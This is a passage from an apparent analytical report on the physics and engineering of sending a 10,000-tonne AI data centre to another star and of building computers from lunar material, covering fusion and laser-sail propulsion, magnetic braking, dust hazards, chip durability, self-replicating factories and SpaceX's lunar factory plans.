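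If SpaceX met this date, landed 100 tonnes at the first attempt, and then delivered ten times as much at each new window, it would send 1,000 tonnes in 2033 and 10,000 in 2035. Even with such fast growth, the light data centre could not reach Mars before late 2035, and SpaceX would have no room for any other cargo in that window.

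## Sending a data centre to another star

Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, is leaving the solar system at 17 km per second. At that speed, it would take 75,000 years to cover the 4.25 light-years to Proxima Centauri. *Propulsion Trades for a 2035-2040 Solar Gravitational Lens Mission* (2026) examines ways of sending a telescope to 650 times the Earth's distance from the Sun in 20 years, which requires an average speed of 154 km per second. Even at that average speed, the telescope would take more than 8,000 years to reach Proxima Centauri. To arrive within a human lifetime, a data centre would have to travel at several per cent of the speed of light.

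### The energy of motion

An object of mass m moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of

E = (γ − 1) × m × c², where γ = 1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²).

At 0.1c, γ is 1.00504. The light reference data centre has a mass of 10 million kg, so it would carry

0.00504 × 10^7 × 9 × 10^16 = 4.5 × 10^21 joules.

The school formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², is about 1 per cent too low at 0.1c and 3 per cent too low at 0.2c. For comparison, humanity uses roughly 6.4 × 10^20 joules of primary energy a year, an average of 20 terawatts (trillion watts).

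| Speed | Time to Proxima Centauri | Kinetic energy of 10,000 tonnes | World energy use for | Output of a 1-gigawatt power plant for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 420 years | 4.5 × 10^19 joules | 26 days | 1,400 years |
| 0.05c | 85 years | 1.1 × 10^21 joules | 1.8 years | 36,000 years |
| 0.1c | 42 years | 4.5 × 10^21 joules | 7 years | 143,000 years |
| 0.2c | 21 years | 1.9 × 10^22 joules | 29 years | 590,000 years |

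The heavy data centre would need twice as much energy at each speed. The last column shows why the data centre cannot power its own thrusters on a trip to another star, although it could on the way to Mars. Its one-gigawatt power supply would take at least 143,000 years to bring it to 0.1c, however good the thrusters were.

### Fuel for a fusion rocket

Chemical rockets are far too slow for these speeds, because burning hydrogen with oxygen releases only about 10 megajoules per kilogram. Nuclear reactions release around 100 million megajoules per kilogram (Bailer-Jones 2026, *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*). If all of that energy accelerated the exhaust, it would leave the rocket at about 0.05c.

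Designs for fusion rockets often assume 10,000 km per second, or 0.033c. Most would fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, with helium-3, a light form of helium. The products of this reaction are all electrically charged, so a magnetic field can direct them backwards.

To reach 0.1c, or 30,000 km per second, the rocket equation gives

starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(30,000 ÷ 10,000) = e^3 = 20.

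The light data centre would therefore need 190,000 tonnes of fuel to fly past Proxima Centauri. But it would cross the inner part of the system within hours, so a data centre meant to work there has to stop. Stopping doubles the delta-v and squares the mass ratio, because the rocket must first accelerate the fuel it will use for braking.

| Cruising speed | Mass ratio, fly-by | Fuel, fly-by | Mass ratio, with stop | Fuel, with stop |
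|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 1.35 | 3,500 tonnes | 1.8 | 8,200 tonnes |
| 0.05c | 4.5 | 35,000 tonnes | 20 | 190,000 tonnes |
| 0.1c | 20 | 190,000 tonnes | 400 | 4 million tonnes |
| 0.2c | 400 | 4 million tonnes | 160,000 | 1.6 billion tonnes |

A craft that cruises at 0.05c and stops needs no more fuel than one that flies past at 0.1c. A better engine, with an exhaust speed of 0.05c, would reduce the mass ratios for a 0.1c cruise to about 7 for a fly-by and 55 with a stop.

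At higher speeds, the relativistic rocket equation replaces the ordinary one:

starting mass ÷ final mass = [(1 + v/c) ÷ (1 − v/c)]^(c ÷ 2u),

where u is the exhaust speed. For a fly-by with the same fusion engine, the correction is about 1 per cent at 0.1c and 9 per cent at 0.2c. At 0.5c, the ratio is 14 million instead of the 3 million that the ordinary equation gives.

Antimatter would allow much lower mass ratios. *The optimisation of low-acceleration interstellar relativistic rocket trajectories using genetic algorithms* (2017) assumes an exhaust speed of 0.5c for a rocket that combines protons with antiprotons. Such a rocket could cruise at 0.2c and stop with a mass ratio of 2.25, or 12,500 tonnes of propellant for the light data centre, half of it antimatter. Particle accelerators have made only nanograms of antimatter, and making 6,250 tonnes would take at least as much energy as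 the world uses in 1,700 years.

The engine must also release its energy quickly. Suppose a fusion rocket burns its 190,000 tonnes of fuel over 10 years to reach 0.1c. The exhaust alone then carries away 30 terawatts, one and a half times the power that humanity uses. That is 3 million kilowatts per tonne of data centre, 30,000 times the power per tonne that SpaceX is targeting for its satellites. Bailer-Jones notes that the developers of the direct fusion drive, a proposed engine that would heat deuterium with a fusion reactor, are aiming for far less power per tonne than a fast interstellar rocket needs.

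A fission fragment rocket with a 1-gigawatt reactor could carry the light data centre to Proxima Centauri and stop there in about 2,300 years. In this kind of rocket, the fragments of split atoms escape from dust-sized grains of fuel and become the exhaust. Bailer-Jones describes a design with a 110-tonne engine and an exhaust speed of 5,170 km per second. The trip would use some 5,400 tonnes of fuel. Both the travel time and the fuel figure assume that the whole gigawatt goes into the exhaust.

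### Project Daedalus and its successor

The best-known design for a fusion starship is Project Daedalus, which volunteers of the British Interplanetary Society developed in the 1970s. Lasers would compress and ignite 250 fuel pellets per second. Each pellet would release 170 gigajoules, so the engine would run at 42 terawatts, about twice the world's energy use. According to *PROJECT ICARUS* (2010), the first of the ship's two stages had 1,690 tonnes of structure and 46,000 tonnes of propellant, and would burn for just over two years.

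The Project Daedalus rocket would have weighed more than 50,000 tonnes and carried a payload of 450 tonnes. It would have reached 12.3% of the speed of light and, with no means of stopping, flown past Barnard's Star, six light-years away, after about 50 years.

Daedalus needed at least 110 tonnes at launch for every tonne of payload. At the same ratio, the light data centre would need a rocket of 1.1 million tonnes. The rocket equation alone gives about 400,000 tonnes to reach Daedalus's speed, so engines, tanks and structure nearly triple the mass. A rocket with the same total delta-v could cruise at about 0.06c and still stop at Proxima Centauri, after a journey of 70 years.

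Existing fusion experiments are far from this performance. In 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California became the first to get more energy from a pellet than its lasers had delivered to it. Bailer-Jones notes that such experiments have yielded about 10,000 times less energy per pellet than Daedalus assumed. Daedalus would also fire 21.6 million pellets a day, while the facility, according to Bailer-Jones, fired one or two.

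Helium-3 is also scarce. It makes up three-fifths of the fuel by mass, so stopping from 0.1c would take 2.4 million tonnes of it. Common estimates put the amount in the Moon's soil at about a million tonnes. The Daedalus team planned to extract its supply from Jupiter's atmosphere, which holds far more.

Project Icarus, the successor to Daedalus, set out to design a craft that could stop at a nearby star. *Project Icarus* (2016) describes the goal as delivering about 200 tonnes, one-fiftieth the mass of the light data centre, in under 100 years, and leaves open whether fusion can do it.

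### Pushing with light

A laser sail avoids the fuel problem because the power source stays at home. Light carries momentum, and a mirror that reflects a beam of power P feels a force of 2P ÷ c. That force is tiny. A gigawatt pushes with 6.7 newtons, about the weight of 700 grams on Earth. The beam power for a craft of mass m and acceleration a is therefore

P = m × a × c ÷ 2.

*Optical Flashes from Beam-Driven Light Sails* (2026) calculates that a 10-gigawatt beam can accelerate 7 kg at 1 g (Earth's gravity), and a 10-terawatt beam can do the same for 7 tonnes. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate programme has committed to 10 gigawatts of data centres in the United States. The light reference data centre would need 15,000 terawatts at that acceleration.

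Lower acceleration needs less power, but the craft travels much farther before it reaches full speed. The beam spreads with distance, so keeping it on the sail over that longer path takes a larger lens or mirror. The table assumes near-infrared light and a sail as wide as the lens. Distances are in astronomical units (au), where 1 au is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

| Time to reach 0.1c | Beam power | Compared with world energy use | Distance covered | Width of sail and lens |
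|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 days, at 1 g | 15,000 terawatts | 720 times | 310 au | 11 km |
| 1 year | 1,400 terawatts | 70 times | 3,200 au | 35 km |
| 10 years | 140 terawatts | 7 times | 32,000 au (half a light-year) | 110 km |

The total energy is the same in each row, at 4.5 × 10^22 joules of light, or 70 years of world energy use. Only a tenth of it becomes the craft's kinetic energy, and the reflected light carries away the rest. The mass of the sail and losses in the lasers would raise these figures.

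Engineers can avoid most of these difficulties by making the craft extremely light. A craft of a few grams can accelerate so quickly that it reaches full speed while still close to the laser. In *Photonic Lightsails* (2025), a 10-square-metre sail accelerates over a distance of 10 million km, and a laser array about 1 km wide can keep the beam on it. *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017) gives a transmitter width of about 300 km for a 450-tonne craft with a sail 9 km wide.

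Robert Forward, the physicist who first proposed laser sails in 1962, later designed a large one that could stop. *Solar One* (2020) describes it as a 64-tonne payload sail inside a 644-tonne ring-shaped sail 100 km wide. A 7.2-terawatt laser would accelerate both to 0.21c in about 40 years. Near the target, the ring would separate and reflect light from a 26-terawatt laser back onto the payload sail to slow it down. The light would pass through a lens 1,000 km wide.

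Scaling up the payload sail from 64 to 10,000 tonnes would raise the power of the two lasers to about 1,100 and 4,100 terawatts. Forward's design shows that a laser sail can brake in principle, but this takes very high laser power. Bailer-Jones's statement that laser sails have no means of braking is true of the small sails now under study.

### Breakthrough Starshot

Breakthrough Starshot is the most detailed plan for a small sail. The billionaire Yuri Milner announced it in 2016 and pledged $100 million for research. The project aimed to send sails past Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima Centauri, at 0.2c.

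*The Breakthrough Starshot System Model* (Parkin, 2018) presents a design chosen to minimise cost. It has a sail 4.1 metres wide and a total mass of 3.6 grams, including one gram of payload. A 200-gigawatt laser array 2.7 km wide pushes the sail for nine minutes, accelerating it at up to 14,900 g. Each launch uses 63 gigawatt-hours of stored energy, as much as the reference data centre uses in 63 hours, and 2.9 per cent of that energy becomes kinetic energy. At that efficiency, bringing the light data centre to 0.2c would take a thousand years of world energy use.

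Most of the cost is the $8 billion laser array. The energy for each launch costs $6 million, so the operator could send thousands of sails. But delivering 10,000 tonnes one gram at a time would take 10 billion launches, or about 170,000 years at nine minutes each, and none of the sails could stop. Payloads could grow somewhat, since Parkin found that ten times the payload would cost only 2.7 times as much. Starshot matters for AI mainly if a very small cargo could brake on arrival and then build copies of itself.

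The project has stalled. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* quoted its director, Pete Worden, as saying "We have put the program on hold". Philip Lubin, whose work inspired the project, told the magazine that most of the $100 million never came. His group received less than $200,000 over eight years.

James Benford, who led the project's sail team for several years, disputes the magazine's account in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026). He writes that the project paused in 2024 to restructure and seek wider support, and that nobody has cancelled it. He estimates that the first phase cost $25 million and argues that it met its goal of finding credible solutions to the main problems. The final report is still unpublished, and he acknowledges that the solutions are concepts that need experiments.

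These concepts are far from a working system. The current design combines 100 million small lasers into one 100-gigawatt beam. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026), Benford estimates that the array's size and power are about 100,000 times beyond the state of the art. Researchers have combined tens of lasers in the laboratory and made pieces of sail material a few millimetres wide. According to *Propellantless space exploration* (2025), nobody has flown a beam-driven sail in orbit. Benford also estimates that lasers would have to become hundreds to thousands of times cheaper. Kelvin Long, another early participant, told Scientific American that a launch was perhaps 30 or 40 years away.

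### Braking with a magnetic sail

A heavy craft could save fuel by using a magnetic sail to brake against the thin gas between the stars. The sail is a huge loop of superconducting wire, which carries current without resistance. Its magnetic field turns back the protons ahead of the craft, and each one takes away some of the craft's momentum.

Protons moving at 0.1c are hard to turn, so the loop needs a current of about 420,000 amperes. Gros (2017), in *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails*, simulated the protons' paths and found that earlier work had overestimated the braking. In one comparison, the loop's effective area (the area of a solid disc that would stop as many protons) was about a quarter of the earlier value. The effective area is only 8 per cent of the loop's area at the start of braking, and it grows as the craft slows down.

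Gros worked out two trips to Proxima Centauri at an initial 0.1c, with wire and cargo of roughly equal mass. His equations also give the size of the loop for the light data centre:

| Length of trip | Gros's craft | Loop for the light data centre | Mass of its wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 years | 1,500 tonnes, loop radius 1,600 km | radius 4,500 km | 2,200 tonnes |
| 100 years | 400 tonnes, loop radius 430 km | radius 2,200 km | 1,100 tonnes |

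Large craft gain more from this method. Doubling a loop's radius doubles the mass of the wire but quadruples the area it encloses, so small craft need much more wire in proportion to their mass. For a 4-tonne craft at 0.08c, *Combining Magnetic and Electric Sails for Interstellar Deceleration* (2016) finds that braking takes 56 years with equipment four times as heavy as the craft, and 54 years with equipment ten times as heavy.

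For the 58-year trip, a fusion rocket would need about 230,000 tonnes of fuel to bring the data centre and its magnetic sail to 0.1c. A rocket that braked with its engine instead would cruise at 0.073c to arrive in the same time, and would need 800,000 tonnes. For the 100-year trip, the rocket with the sail would need more fuel, 210,000 tonnes, compared with about 120,000 for a rocket that cruised at 0.042c and braked with its engine.

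The wire must also withstand a tension of about 390,000 newtons, because the field pushes the loop outwards. Reinforcing the wire with the best carbon fibre would more than double its mass. The loop slows the craft only to about 100 km per second, so a small amount of fuel or the target star's wind must slow it the rest of the way.

The Sun and its nearest neighbours lie in gas clouds that extend about 15 light-years, for which Gros assumes a density of 0.1 protons per cubic centimetre. Farther out, the density can be 20 times lower, and the same loop would need 20 times the distance to stop.

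### Gas and dust at a tenth of the speed of light

The gas that slows a magnetic sail also hits the front of the craft, along with grains of dust. The next table gives the energy of single grains, assuming they are rock with a density of 3 grams per cubic centimetre.

| Grain | Energy at 0.1c | Energy at 0.2c |
|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.1 micrometres, a common size | 0.006 joules | 0.02 joules |
| Radius 1 micrometre | 6 joules | 23 joules |
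| Radius 15 micrometres | 19,000 joules | 79,000 joules |
| 1 milligram, about 0.9 mm wide | 450 million joules (110 kg of TNT) | 1.9 billion joules (440 kg of TNT) |

Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, calculated the damage to a gram-scale craft on its way to Alpha Centauri. At 0.2c, dust would wear away about 0.5 mm of quartz, and more if the craft met denser gas and dust. Heavy atoms in the gas would damage quartz to a depth of about 0.1 mm. A 15-micrometre grain could destroy the craft, but the team considered such a collision extremely unlikely.

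A data centre is a much larger target, but it can carry a shield. If it were packed into a cylinder 20 metres wide that flies end-on, it would sweep up only about 50 milligrams of dust on the way, at the gas density that Hoang and colleagues use. *Interstellar communication. VII. Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (2017) recommends a shield 1 cm thick plus 1 mm for every parsec (3.26 light-years) at 0.1c. A graphite shield for the cylinder would weigh about 8 tonnes. One covering a square kilometre would weigh 25,000 tonnes, so panels and radiators must travel folded or edge-on.

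Rare large grains are the greater danger. By Hoang and colleagues' formula, a 1-milligram grain at 0.1c would vaporise about two litres of graphite, enough to break through such a shield. The number of large grains along the route is poorly known, and a wider craft would hit more of them.

All these results are calculated, because nobody has tested dust impacts at such speeds. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) gives a more cautious assessment for large craft, suggesting that only a thick, massive front shield would be certain to work. It proposes a layer of ice that refrigerated tubes would keep renewing.

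### Decades without sunlight

Solar panels are useless between the stars. A reactor would need only about 55 tonnes of fissile uranium to supply a gigawatt of electricity for 42 years, but it would weigh 4,000 tonnes by the optimistic estimate used for Mars, and 150,000 tonnes if it weighed as much per kilowatt as NASA's Kilopower design. It would also need radiators for its own waste heat, besides those for the chips.

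No space reactor has run for even a few years. Some naval reactors run for more than 30 years without refuelling, so a core can last that long, but crews maintain the pumps and turbines around it. *Propulsion Trades for a 2035-2040 Solar Gravitational Lens Mission*, which considers a far smaller craft, still lists the reliability of power systems over decades as future work.

The chips would probably fail before the fuel ran out. In Meta's Llama 3 training run, about one GPU in ten caused an interruption each year. If every fault were permanent, only about 1 per cent of the chips would still work after 42 years. If one fault in ten were permanent, 65 per cent would still work after 42 years, but only about 1 per cent after the 420-year trip at 0.01c.

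Switching nearly everything off during the journey would make more sense. A dormant chip avoids the wear that heat and current cause, and a small reactor could power heaters, navigation and occasional tests. Voyager 1 has worked for 49 years on a few hundred watts or less from decaying plutonium, though its electronics are far simpler and coarser than those of a modern GPU. The operator would have to choose the storage carefully, because flash memory can lose its contents after a decade or so without power.

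Cosmic rays damage chips even when the chips are switched off. On its way to Mars, NASA's Curiosity rover measured a dose rate of about 17 rads a year. The rate is higher outside the Sun's magnetic field. If it is twice as high, the chips would receive about 1,500 rads on a 42-year trip and 15,000 on a 420-year trip. The dose on the longer trip would far exceed the 2,000 rads at which memory began to behave irregularly in Google's proton tests. Cosmic rays also include heavy nuclei such as iron, which do more damage per particle. Gros mentions self-healing transistors as one possible remedy.

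At Proxima Centauri, the data centre could unfold its solar panels. The star is so dim that the panels would have to orbit at about 4 per cent of the Earth's distance from the Sun to receive as much light as they do near Earth. The star also has strong flares. On arrival, the computer would be at least 42 years out of date, and a later, faster craft might have overtaken it.

### Which limits could change

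Known physics allows a 10,000-tonne data centre to reach another star, but the trip would take at least 4.25 years. The data centre could not reach 0.1c with chemical rockets, or within a few centuries on a gigawatt of onboard power.

The fast trips need more energy than humanity now produces. Benford cites Parkin's observation that the world's energy production has doubled about every 40 years since 1800. If that growth continued, production would reach the 140 terawatts needed for a ten-year laser push in about 110 years, and the 15,000 terawatts needed for a 1 g push in about 380. Both figures assume that all of the world's energy goes to the laser. Solar panels in space could also power it. If they produced 400 watts per square metre and the laser were 50 per cent efficient, a 140-terawatt beam would need 700,000 square kilometres of panels, about twice the area of Germany.

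At 0.01c, energy is no longer the main obstacle. A fusion rocket could bring the light data centre to that speed and stop it again with 8,200 tonnes of fuel. If the first burn lasted 20 years, the engine would run at about 370 gigawatts. The mission would need a fusion engine of that power and a computer that still works after four centuries, and nobody has built either.

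## Building computers from material found in space

A factory on another world could make the heavy parts of a data centre from local rock, so rockets would have to carry only the factory and whatever it cannot make. SpaceX plans to do this on the Moon, and a colony around another star would have little choice but to do the same. How much launch mass this saves depends on the factory's closure, the share of its own parts, by mass or by type, that it can make itself.

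### Why the last few per cent matter

When closure is measured by mass,

mass built = mass imported ÷ (1 − closure).

Each imported tonne is enough to build 20 tonnes of new factory at 95 per cent closure and 100 tonnes at 99 per cent. The table shows a factory that starts at 100 tonnes and doubles in mass every year.

| Year | New factory built | Imports at 95% closure | Imports at 99% | Imports at 99.9% |
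|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 tonnes | 5 tonnes | 1 tonne | 0.1 tonnes |
| 10 | 51,200 tonnes | 2,560 tonnes | 512 tonnes | 51 tonnes |
| 20 | 52 million tonnes | 2.6 million tonnes | 524,000 tonnes | 52,000 tonnes |

Raising closure from 95 to 99 per cent cuts imports to a fifth, but the factory's growth brings them back to their earlier level in a little over two years. If Earth can send only 2,560 tonnes a year, a factory with 95 per cent closure stops growing exponentially after year 10 and adds 51,200 tonnes a year from then on. Near Earth, that may be enough. Around another star, the factory's only imports are those its first ship brought, so it must reach full closure or stop when they run out.

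### NASA's 1980 lunar factory

The best-known design for a self-copying factory came from a ten-week NASA summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982). As Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe it, a 100-tonne "seed" lands on the Moon, and its robots spend a year setting it up. They use focused sunlight to melt soil into a basalt floor, unpack the machines and raise a roof of solar cells over a disc 120 metres wide. Mining robots then dig up soil, a chemical plant separates it with hydrofluoric acid, and other machines cast, cut and assemble the parts. The seed draws about 1.7 megawatts and makes another 100 tonnes of factory in a year.

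The mass and the copying time are assumptions, which Freitas and Zachary call trial values. They picked 100 tonnes partly because it matched the lunar payload of about four Apollo missions and lay between earlier estimates. Their forecasts also depend heavily on how the factories cooperate. After ten years, annual output reaches about 50,000 tonnes if each factory builds only its own copy, and about a million tonnes if all of them work together on each new copy. After 18 years, the figures are 13 million and 4 billion tonnes.

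Freitas and Zachary's analysis of raw materials is more useful. For several lists of elements, they calculated how many tonnes of lunar soil a factory must process to get every element in one tonne of product. A factory made of 18 elements needs 45 tonnes of soil for each tonne of its mass. One made of the 84 elements that US industry used in the 1970s needs 2,984 tonnes, because some of them are very rare on the Moon. In both cases, the first 2 to 14 tonnes supply more than 90 per cent of the product's mass.

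They therefore suggest that a lunar factory could stop at 90 to 95 per cent closure and import the rest as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make. To reach full closure, a factory should use as few chemical elements as possible, which is difficult if it has to make modern chips, because they require about 60.

### Freitas's interstellar probe

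In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, Freitas (1980) had already designed a system that would import nothing. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book he later co-wrote, describes the paper as the first quantitative engineering analysis of such a probe. The design enlarges the Daedalus starship and adds the ability to stop at its destination. The probe has a mass of 10.7 million tonnes, nearly all fusion fuel, and would deliver a 443-tonne seed to a small moon of a Jupiter-like planet.

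Freitas's 500-tonne self-copying machine would take about 1,000 years to make its first copy, not the 500 often cited. This seed would first grow into a 346,000-tonne factory over 500 years, doubling its mass every 52 years. The factory would then take another 500 years to build one probe. Without the growth phase, the seed's original machines would need 390,000 years to build the probe.

The need to make electronics nearly made the design unworkable. Freitas estimated from the output of factories on Earth that a machine could make its own weight in ordinary parts in about a week, but would need 32 years to make its own weight in chips. Building the factory's computers in time would have taken 709 tonnes of chip-making machines, more than the weight of the whole seed, and as much again to assemble the circuits. He reduced each figure to about 80 tonnes by having simple machines multiply for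 267 years and then rebuild themselves as chip-makers. This assumes that the two kinds of machine share most of their components, which is not true of any chip factory today.

Other parts of the design have become much easier. Freitas allowed 54 tonnes, an eighth of the seed's mass, for six copies of the building instructions, each about 1.1 terabytes. A memory card weighing less than a gram can now hold one copy, although it would not keep the data for 500 years.

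### Starting with less than a complete factory

Later designs start smaller by importing the parts that are hard to make in space. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) begins with 7.7 tonnes of excavators, refineries, 3D printers and remotely controlled robots on the Moon. This equipment cannot copy itself, but it makes a second generation of equipment. The second generation weighs two and a half times as much for the same work because its alloys are poor, though later generations improve.

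"Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization" models a robotic industry on the Moon that imports fewer electronics from Earth over successive generations of equipment, until the sixth generation can make everything it needs. In the cheaper of two cases, 12 tonnes of equipment sent from Earth grow into 156 tonnes of industry with 60 robots. In the faster case, 41 tonnes grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes.

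These results come from a simple spreadsheet model, and small changes in its inputs have large effects. Reducing the share of time with sunlight from 70 to 40 per cent cuts growth more than tenfold. In the model, each printer makes 0.5 kg of parts per hour, but the commercial printers of the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At that speed, a generation could take ten years instead of two. Metzger and colleagues suggest casting most parts in moulds to make up for the slower printing.

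In the slower case, the industry stays near 100 tonnes for years before it starts growing quickly, which the team interprets as agreeing with the 1980 study. This is weak support because the plateau depends on a production rate that the team chose. The model does show why imports must eventually end, since if the Moon never makes its own chips, the mass of chips to be launched also grows exponentially. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) adopts the same approach and estimates that a lunar outpost and the industry's hardware would together cost less than 30 per cent of the space station partners' civil space budgets.

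*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) proposes a 70 kg probe that mines asteroids, prints metal parts from a paste of metal powder and binder, and assembles them with a robotic arm. The probe can copy 47 kg of itself. The other 23 kg, including computers, sensors and solar cells, must come from a stock it brings from Earth.

A conventional probe without the mining and copying equipment would weigh about 25 kg, so each copy saves 2 kg of cargo. It takes about 23 copies to save as much mass as the extra equipment adds. Borgue and Hein also compare other degrees of replication and find a benefit for missions with more than about a dozen probes. A closure of 70 per cent therefore saves little cargo if the missing 30 per cent is nearly everything the customer wanted, and an AI data centre has a similar problem.

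| Design | Starting mass | Growth | Imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas | 443 tonnes | first copy after 1,000 years | none |
| 1980 NASA study | 100 tonnes | doubles in 1 year, after 1 year of setting up | perhaps 4–10% of mass |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes, 12–41 with later deliveries | about 2 years per generation | electronics, until the sixth generation |
| Borgue and Hein | 70 kg, plus stock | ends when the stock runs out | 23 kg per copy |

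Borgue and Hein saw the limits of AI as a main obstacle, because a large automated factory would need software to run it without people. AI has improved greatly since 2020, while mining and manufacturing in space have hardly begun. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), better AI could redesign the probe to suit whatever materials are available in a new star system. The probe would still need the tools to build the new design.

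### What a chip factory needs

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Its newest model weighs about 150 tonnes, more than NASA's entire lunar seed, and ships in about 250 crates. ASML has about 5,000 suppliers, many with suppliers of their own.

A leading factory also has more than a thousand other machines that deposit, etch, clean and inspect each layer. If they average 10 tonnes each, the equipment alone totals at least 10,000 tonnes, as much as the light reference data centre. The factory draws at least 100 megawatts. It needs silicon that is at least 99.9999999 per cent pure, many equally clean gases and acids, and large amounts of water. It also needs air almost free of dust, but lunar soil is mostly fine, abrasive dust.

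Making a 300 mm wafer, the disc of silicon that carries the chips, takes more than 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The wafer weighs 128 grams, so this is about 8,000 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. NASA's lunar factory would have about 150 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of output.

A large chip factory would also make far more chips than a young colony needs. At 100,000 wafers a month and 25 GPUs per wafer, it could make the main processors for the reference data centre in a week (the memory comes from other factories). But the factory needs nearly all of its equipment to make even one chip, so a colony could not start with 1 per cent of the factory and get 1 per cent of the output.

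Freitas and Zachary give a test for whether such a system can ever be complete, based on the average number of new kinds of part needed to produce each part on its list. If the average is one or more, the list never ends. At 0.9, the complete list is ten times as long as the original, and at 0.99 it is a hundred times as long. The world economy passes the test, since it makes all of its own machines. Freitas and Zachary wrote in 1981 that nobody knew the smallest machine economy that could do the same, and it is still unknown.

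### Would cruder chips do?

Metzger and colleagues expect the first lunar chips to have fewer transistors than Earth's but to be good enough. Older chips need much simpler equipment, but they use more energy. Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy roughly in proportion to its size multiplied by the square of its voltage. Compared with a leading chip of today, a chip from the mid-1980s would therefore use

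(1,000 nanometres ÷ 15 nanometres) × (5 volts ÷ 0.7 volts)² = about 3,400 times as much.

The table applies this to the reference data centre, at 100 kilowatts per tonne.

| Chips | Energy per operation | Power for the same output | Mass | Extra doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 2.4 × 10^-13 joules | 1 GW | 10,000 tonnes | 0 |
| Mid-2000s | 2 × 10^-12 joules | 9 GW | 90,000 tonnes | 3 |
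| Mid-1980s | 8 × 10^-10 joules | 3,400 GW | 34 million tonnes | 12 |

The figures for old chips are optimistic because they are based on today's circuit designs made with the old manufacturing process. An NVIDIA processor from 2007 used about 1,400 times as much energy per operation as the reference data centre, not nine times, partly because it did more precise arithmetic and was not designed for AI. Memory would also be a problem, because storing the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take about 15 million memory chips of the kind common in the late 1980s.

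Crude chips would delay an industry that keeps doubling, but they would not stop it. Twelve extra doublings take 12 years at NASA's assumed rate and about 600 years at Freitas's. The colony could also use its first chips to run the factories that make better ones. *Self replicating probes in SETI*, a paper from Carleton University, proposes printing neural-network circuits from local materials and describes self-replication technology as "imminent". Printed circuits would not need a chip factory, but their parts are much larger than even a 1980s transistor, so they would probably use more energy and run more slowly than crude chips.

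### Cells and seeds

Living things suggest that a factory can be very small. An *E. coli* bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, carries roughly a megabyte of genetic instructions, and can copy itself with full closure in about an hour from sugar and a few salts. An acorn grows into a solar collector weighing several tonnes, and a single human cell grows into a body with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. A compact seed can therefore build both a power supply and a powerful computer, so no law of physics requires a 10,000-tonne factory.

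But cells can do this only in water at mild temperatures, and they build mainly from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Dry lunar soil contains only about 100 parts per million of carbon, though the polar ice has more. No cell makes aluminium, solar panels or silicon chips, so cells are no guide to how small a factory for those products could be. A human brain also needs a mother, years of food and a long education to develop.

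Even bacteria seldom live alone, and Metzger and colleagues point out that species depend on a network of other species. They expect lunar industry to work similarly, as a network of specialised sites. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) likewise expects a replicator to be a collection of different machines that can copy themselves only as a group, and it rejects the comparison to a bacterium.

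The analogy would be much stronger if engineers could build general-purpose machines that place individual atoms or molecules. Nobody can build such nanotechnology yet, and Freitas, Metzger and colleagues all left it out of their estimates. The 30-gram replicator that Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg proposed would depend on something like it.

### Making things from lunar soil

Solar panels are a sensible first product because they make up about 40 per cent of the light data centre's mass. According to the blog post *How to build a lunar mass driver*, Blue Origin has demonstrated a process for making a working solar panel from simulant, an imitation of lunar soil made from rock on Earth. The company melts the simulant and passes a current through it, which separates out silicon, iron and aluminium and releases oxygen.

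Lunar rock is poor ore, according to the same post. A tonne of similar rock on Earth contains metals worth about $1,300 but sells as gravel for $20, because separating the metals takes too much energy. Cheap solar power on the Moon would help, if the factory can make enough panels.

Manufacturing and assembly in space are at an early stage. Borgue and Hein note that the space station has had a 3D printer that uses plastic since 2016, and that the company Planetary Resources has printed an object from powdered meteorite. In 2024, a European printer on the station made its first metal parts. The same year, NASA cancelled OSAM-1, a mission to refuel a satellite and assemble an antenna in orbit. NASA also reported that year that three laboratory robots had built a shelter-sized structure from 256 identical blocks, though repairing a refinery would take far more capable robots.

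### SpaceX's lunar factories

SpaceX's plans are much more ambitious. Its prospectus describes lunar factories that would make AI satellites from local material and chips from Earth (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*). The local materials would include aluminium, titanium and silicon (Gerut, 2026, *‘Pure insanity’*). Robots would do most of the work. Musk told investors in August that this would happen "faster than you think" (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*).

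According to SpacePolicyOnline, Musk said in February that SpaceX might launch up to a terawatt of computing a year from Earth, and that going further would require factories on the Moon. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, a terawatt of computing would weigh 10 million tonnes, the most he expects Starship ever to lift in a year.

Whether lunar factories would reduce the number of launches depends on what counts as a chip. Assuming the Starship figures used for Mars and a delta-v of 6 km per second, a ship carrying 100 tonnes of cargo to the Moon needs about 1,000 tonnes of propellant, or ten tanker flights. Delivering each 100 tonnes therefore takes 11 launches, even if the ship never returns. The table compares ways of supplying one gigawatt of satellites.

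| Sent from Earth | Mass | Closure | Launches from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete satellites, to low Earth orbit | 10,000 tonnes | – | 100 |
| Complete Kyber Galaxy racks, to the Moon | 4,000 tonnes | 60% | about 450 |
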